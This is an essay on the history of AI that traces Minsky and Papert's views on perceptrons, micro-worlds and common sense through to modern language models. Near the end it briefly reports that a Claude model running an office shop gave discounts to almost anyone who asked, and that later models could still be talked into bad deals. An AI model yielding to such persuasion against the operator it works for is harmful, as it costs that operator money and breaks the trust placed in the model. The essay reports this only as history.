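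Successive local approximation can therefore train layered machines, but Minsky and Papert's suspicion of it remains partly justified because nobody can guarantee that it will succeed. The method can reach a point where every small change makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere, as happened in both of the 1985 failures. Rumelhart and colleagues seldom encountered this problem except in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more usually let the method avoid it. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest identified a more general obstacle in 1988, when they proved that deciding whether a network of just three threshold units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. No fast algorithm can do this in every case unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. But the theorem concerns only the worst case, so a method may still work on most of the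 problems people care about.

The 1986 paper is also relevant to terminal learning. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to output the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs didn't indicate who belonged to which family. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right. One hidden unit distinguished English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third the branch of the family.

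Minsky and Papert were right that a single weight means little, since the researchers had to look at all 24 weights from the people to a hidden unit to see what the unit did. The researchers had also made the weights decay slightly during training so that the useful ones would stand out. But the later layers used these learned distinctions to answer new questions without anyone first turning them into anything like a program, which is strong evidence against the second premise.

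### Papert's reply in 1988

By then neural networks were fashionable again, and many of their supporters blamed *Perceptrons* for the years the field had lost. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold their version as a fairy tale. Neural networks were Snow White, and he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to kill her so that her sister, programmed AI, could keep the Pentagon's money. He admitted to "some hostility" in the research, partly because he thought people were wasting funds on misleading applications. But he said he and Minsky had wanted to understand perceptrons, not to kill them, and that more than half the book was about what perceptrons could do.

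This is a fair defence of the book's theorems, but less so of the booklet, where Minsky and Papert went well beyond what they could prove and told a general audience that layered machines would probably disappoint.

Papert's technical objections were more substantial. He pointed out that one network needed 2,232 repetitions to learn to tell whether two inputs differ. (Rumelhart and colleagues had reported this as 558 sweeps through the four possible patterns.) The network was learning two tasks at once, outputting yes for one-zero and outputting yes for zero-one, and each is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that for perceptrons the extra work of combining tasks in this way can be arbitrarily large, and he thought supporters of the new networks should show that theirs avoided this problem before making large claims.

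Papert also complained that every demonstration so far was a toy. In a new chapter for the reissue of *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky suggested that the whole theory might be "built on quicksand", because nobody had shown that the networks would still perform well at a realistic size. Papert expected that they would "scale very badly". He added that the experiments all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant to criticize the excitement about new hardware, but the remark also counts against the booklet. If he was right, the computers of the time were good enough to test the booklet's suspicion about layered machines, but the method was missing.

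### Learning and meaning in today's networks

Papert was right to ask for evidence about scale, but the evidence went against him. Large networks trained with back-propagation now hold conversations, write software and prove new mathematical theorems. Many have hundreds of billions of weights, while the family-tree network had fewer than a thousand. Their success does not show that learning can do without prior structure, because people designed the layout of these networks, and much of what the networks learn comes from text, in which other people had already put their knowledge into symbols.

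These networks can also learn from examples given while they are in use. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI told GPT-3, a trained language model, that to do a "farduddle", an invented noun, means to jump up and down really fast. After seeing one worked example with a different word, the model used "farduddle" correctly in a sentence. This is close to the ability that had interested Minsky and Papert in children. The model's weights did not change, so its ability to learn the word came from the numbers it had acquired in training, which should not happen if the argument about terminal learning were right.

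A model usually retains what it learns this way only while the text remains in its input. Developers can carry it over to a later conversation by training the model further, but many products instead save notes in ordinary language and add them to the input again. These notes are much closer to the memory Minsky and Papert wanted, because they are symbolic descriptions that both people and programs can read.

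Researchers have made some progress in reading the networks themselves. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas, which the sentence did not mention. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". As in the family-tree network, the meaning lay in patterns across many units, not in single weights. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

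## Knowledge, common sense and micro-worlds

The programs Minsky and Papert admired could each do only one kind of task. Evans's program solved analogy puzzles, Winston's learned about structures of blocks, and adapting one to a new task usually required a major redesign. A person can often work out how to do something new, or ask someone, or read a book. Minsky and Papert attributed much of the difference to common sense. People teach one another with a few informal explanations and examples, and the listener fills in the trivial details. A machine would need the same everyday knowledge to learn this way, and the last part of the booklet is about how to supply it.

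### Power or knowledge

Minsky and Papert begin by complaining that AI is in a "crisis of identity", because researchers have pursued technical methods until the methods lost touch with their original goals. Their example is automatic theorem proving. A typical program takes a set of statements, such as the axioms of group theory or the facts that pencils are at desks and desks are in houses, and tries to prove or disprove other statements from them. It does a presentable job on simple problems with few facts, but "grinds to an exponential stop" as the problems and the number of facts grow.

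Suppose a proof takes five steps, and at each step the program can use any of 10 facts. A blind search has 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences to try. With 100 facts it has 10 billion, even though the proof still takes five steps. Extra knowledge can therefore make this kind of program too slow to be useful, although it would often help a mathematician.

Minsky and Papert describe two ways to improve such a program. The power strategy is to look for faster or parallel computers, stronger rules of deduction and better search methods, which should help equally with any body of facts. The knowledge strategy is to look for better ways to express particular kinds of knowledge and to recognise when each is useful. On this view, a scientist solves a new problem mainly with well-organised facts, models, analogies and plans. Very clever people may have much the same general methods as everyone else but know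 more about organising their knowledge.

Minsky and Papert preferred the knowledge strategy. They admitted that nobody held either position in its extreme form, and called the contrast "a caricature" of a trade-off they did not yet know how to discuss. They thought that an intelligent person also acquires procedures for organising further knowledge, and learns to keep general methods from producing irrelevant conclusions.

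### The engineer's fairy tale

A finished proof leaves out the rules of thumb that helped the mathematician find it and the knowledge a reader needs to use the result for other purposes. Minsky and Papert illustrate the second kind of knowledge with a story about an engineer.

Minsky and Papert describe an engineer studying how a physical system responds to vibration. He begins with what they call a fairy tale, in which the parts are perfectly rigid, there is no friction, and the forces obey Hooke's law (a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch). According to his equations, the system offers infinite resistance at a certain frequency. That is absurd, but he doesn't discard the result, because he has seen this absurdity before and knows that it points to a resonance, a strong response to vibration, somewhere near that frequency.

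A heavy machine with a small weight attached by a spring behaves this way. If the weight has mass m and would bounce on its own at frequency f₀, then when the machine shakes at frequency f, the weight loads it like a mass of m / (1 − (f/f₀)²). At low frequencies this is about m. At nine tenths of f₀ it is more than 5m, and at f₀ the denominator is zero, so the load is infinite. Friction keeps the load finite in a real machine, but the frictionless formula still correctly identifies f₀ as the frequency to check.

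The engineer's second model adds friction and interactions between the parts. It still treats the parts as rigid, so he knows it is probably very bad at distant frequencies and uses it only near the resonance. There he might find two finite resonances close together, which would explain the infinite resistance in the first model. If he needs finer detail, he can move on to a third model.

Each of these models is a micro-world, and almost every statement about it would be false if made about the real world. The engineer can use a false model safely because he also knows where it fails and which model to try next. Minsky and Papert regarded using such knowledge as a central problem in AI.

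### Toy blocks

Minsky and Papert planned to build small models of several real situations and then learn to join them. Each model would be a complete problem-solving program whose workings other programs could understand. They especially wanted the resulting system to extend its knowledge by reading books, and suggested starting with the stories in young children's schoolbooks.

One micro-world already existed. Terry Winograd's program, SHRDLU, moved a simulated hand among blocks and pyramids on a screen and discussed them with a person in typed English. The annual report that Licklider and Fredkin edited describes in detail how it worked. If the goal is to put block B3 on block B4, the program goes through these steps:

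1. Check that B3 and B4 are different objects.
2. Find a space on top of B4 that is big enough for B3. If there is none, try to make one.
3. Grasp B3. If the hand is holding something else, put that down first. If anything is on top of B3, move it elsewhere.
4. Move the hand until B3 is over the space.
5. Let go, as long as something will support B3.

Each step is a goal with its own procedure. If there is a pyramid on B3, the program must put it somewhere in the third step, which means finding a space, grasping the pyramid, moving it and letting go. The procedure for putting therefore calls the one for grasping, which may in turn call the one for putting. This is a small example of heterarchy. The program plans all the movements before it makes any, and if one choice fails, it goes back and tries another.

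SHRDLU also records its larger goals and the reason for each. In the sample conversation, the person asks why it picked up a green pyramid and then keeps asking why. Each answer gives a higher-level goal, from clearing a red cube to building a stack, until the program replies that the person asked it to. The meanings of phrases are procedures too. "A red cube" becomes a short program that looks for a red block with equal sides. After the person defines a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU can build one from the definition.

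Minsky and Papert considered this a major advance, but told readers to approach the conversation "with some skepticism". The vocabulary was very thin, and the exchange worked because the person stayed within what the program could handle. When the person asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, SHRDLU replied that it didn't know. When told to stack two pyramids, it tried and failed. The answer was implicit in SHRDLU's procedures, but the program had no easy way to examine them. It therefore fell short of the plan's requirement that programs understand one another's workings.

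The physics of SHRDLU's world was also very simple. An object rests on whatever is directly below its centre of gravity, so it can have only one support, and a block that bridges a gap has none. This rules out the arch that Winston's program had learned. The laboratory's two best-known programs about toy blocks therefore used incompatible definitions of support, and anyone who wanted to combine the programs would first have had to reconcile them.

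### Jack's kite

Stories were much harder. Minsky and Papert listed ideas that any six-year-old understands better than their programs did, including time, owning, intending, preventing and hurrying. Their graduate student Eugene Charniak was developing models of some of them. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) retells a story Charniak used. Penny and Janet go to buy presents for Jack's birthday. Janet chooses a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back".

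The last kite mentioned before the word "it" is the one Jack already owns, but any four-year-old knows that Penny means the new one. A programmer might add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but this is false of marbles and dollar bills. Those exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child who has too many marbles. It's also unclear where the rule belongs, since it isn't really about birthdays, presents or kites.

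Minsky and Papert expected common sense to be a large subject. They wrote that the knowledge needed to get to the airport or change a tyre could fill a small book, and that each new area would fill another catalogue. So they did not expect a system to cope easily with new problems until its knowledge was as broad as a schoolchild's. They thought some of this knowledge had to direct the use of the rest. They did not believe that one could put it all into a huge database without organising it, and doubted that a "uniformly structured network" would do much good.

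### Are micro-worlds worlds?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that the plan confused a world with a set of related facts. In their sense, the world of business or of the theatre consists of objects, purposes, skills and practices that give people's actions a meaning, and it is a local elaboration of the everyday world that everyone shares. Someone who knew nothing about pretending, paying or keeping quiet would not understand a theatre, however many facts about stages and seats they had. Micro-worlds are "isolated meaningless domains", so joining more of them together would never produce the everyday understanding that worlds like business and the theatre depend on.

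Minsky and Papert accepted that physicists often start with simple, isolated systems and gradually combine them. This works in physics because the same laws presumably apply throughout, but they saw no reason to think everyday life had such laws. A child who plays with water for years may learn to recognise many typical cases and respond to each, without having anything like a theory of water.

The best reply from the MIT side is the story of the engineer, who uses one false model until it breaks down, then uses what he knows about the breakdown to find a better one. He doesn't build the real system by adding his models together. Micro-worlds used this way would not have to be pieces of the everyday world. But this reply gives less support to the plan to join micro-worlds together, and it depends on the engineer knowing which model to try next.

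Papert (1968) had already answered a related objection in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus had argued that a program could not work out what words mean in context, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words. Papert replied that the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99 are circular in the same way, since each unknown depends on the other, yet they are easy to solve (x = 100, y = 1).

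Papert was right that mutual dependence does not make a problem unsolvable. But in his example, someone has already chosen the unknowns and written the equations. In Charniak's story, most of the work is finding out which facts matter. Minsky and Papert recognised this problem but had no program that solved it, so Dreyfus had a strong case against their plan, though not a proof that no computer could acquire common sense.

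### What became of the plan

The laboratory tried to move beyond toy blocks. In their proposal to ARPA for 1973, Minsky and Papert called electronic assembly another robot "world". But the micro-worlds never combined to produce everyday understanding. Dreyfus (1992) dates the change in researchers' attitudes to 1972–1977, when they saw that their successes did not generalise and the best laboratories began to work directly on common sense.

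Minsky's own attempt was the frame, a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. Its top levels hold what is always true of the situation, and the slots below are for details, normally filled in advance with expected values. From a birthday frame, a program could infer that the presents are for Jack and that the kite is meant to be one of them. It could not infer from the frame which kite goes back to the shop, and Dreyfus thought any attempt to add the missing rules would fail because the exceptions are endless.

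According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Winograd "lost faith" in AI and began teaching the philosophy of Martin Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. He pointed to the difficulty of formalising the background that determines which goals and strategies are relevant. His judgement is significant because his program had been the plan's main success, though this account of it comes from two of the plan's opponents. Minsky also became less confident. Dreyfus says that Minsky had once thought common sense would take about 100,000 facts, and a generation later called AI the hardest problem science had ever undertaken.

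Particular knowledge did prove useful in narrow fields. DENDRAL, a program from Stanford, worked out chemical structures from mass measurements and competed with human experts. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus quoted the mathematician James Lighthill, who had reviewed AI for the British research council. Lighthill was somewhat encouraged by specialised programs that made full use of human experience, and wholly discouraged by general-purpose ones. Dreyfus took this as support, but it also fits half of the booklet's argument, since knowledge helped and only the hoped-for generality was missing.

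Even narrow fields could be difficult. Dreyfus reports that researchers at Rockefeller University and Cornell spent years on a program to diagnose blood diseases before they gave up. They concluded that experienced doctors recognise patterns without being able to explain in detail how they do it.

The most thorough test of writing down common sense by hand was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat hoped that once people had entered enough knowledge, the system could learn much of the rest by reading, which is close to what Minsky and Papert had proposed. Over almost four decades, his team collected tens of millions of statements, far more than the 100,000 facts Minsky had once thought enough. Cyc had some practical uses, but it never became able to learn most things for itself.

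### The return of the power strategy

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had been the most effective by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first tried to build in what people knew. This helped for a while, but search and learning worked better as computing became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should build machines that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

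The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity was still involved. For example, people had designed image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, which builds in a fact about the world. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, added that learning also needs data, and that a good model of how the data arise can make up for a shortage. These are real limits on Sutton's argument, but neither reply makes writing down common sense by hand look any more promising.

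Papert came close to Sutton's point in 1968, when he accused Dreyfus of judging all digital computers by the "puny machines" of their first decade and asked whether one with a million times the capacity might do better. That was a good question, and it is hard to reconcile with the low expectations of computing power in the booklet.

Theorem proving, Minsky and Papert's example of a method that had gone wrong, also recovered. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A trained network proposed proof steps, and a formal proof checker verified them. Minsky and Papert were right that the theorem provers of their time lacked the knowledge used to find proofs, but AlphaProof acquired much of it through training rather than from rules written by people.

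Language models blur the distinction between the two strategies further. They depend on general methods and enormous computing power, but they learn from text that contains a great deal of human knowledge. Sutton himself said in 2025 that they were partly a way of putting human knowledge into machines. Most have a very uniform structure, a stack of nearly identical layers. Minsky and Papert were probably thinking of networks of linked facts instead. Still, they assumed that people would have to work out how to organise the knowledge, and language models learn much of that organisation in training.

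### Common sense learned from text

Minsky and Papert's account of SHRDLU includes a pair of sentences that later became famous. In one, city councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, and in the other, because "they" advocated revolution. Grammar alone doesn't determine who "they" refers to, but a reader who knows something about councilmen and revolutionaries can tell at once. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of such pairs. By 2019 a language model answered about 90% of a standard set correctly. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Levesque's collaborators Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later declared the challenge defeated, but did not think this proved that the models had common sense.

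AI systems have continued to make mistakes about everyday situations since then. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its office. The model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes at a loss, and told customers it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Later that year, newer models with better tools ran the shop more profitably, though people could still talk them into bad deals. In February 2026 a question spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking because it was so close, while some of the leading ones recommended driving because the car had to be there.

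The car-wash mistake is the kind that Dreyfus had in mind. The models surely had the information that one washes a car at a car wash, but they failed to treat it as relevant. In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated the problem with the example of a baseball manager who sends in a substitute batter. The substitute has a lower overall average than the man he replaces, a higher one in day games, and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. The manager could not learn from more statistics which of these averages to go by.

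Dreyfus thought learning machines would face the same difficulty. A machine would have to collect statistics on an impossible number of combinations of features, and it would probably also require something like human needs and a human body. He considered substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Models without bodies now answer most ordinary questions about birthdays, presents and kites, so he was too pessimistic about what a machine could learn from text. The kite story is no longer much of a test, because it has been in print for decades and models may have been trained on it.
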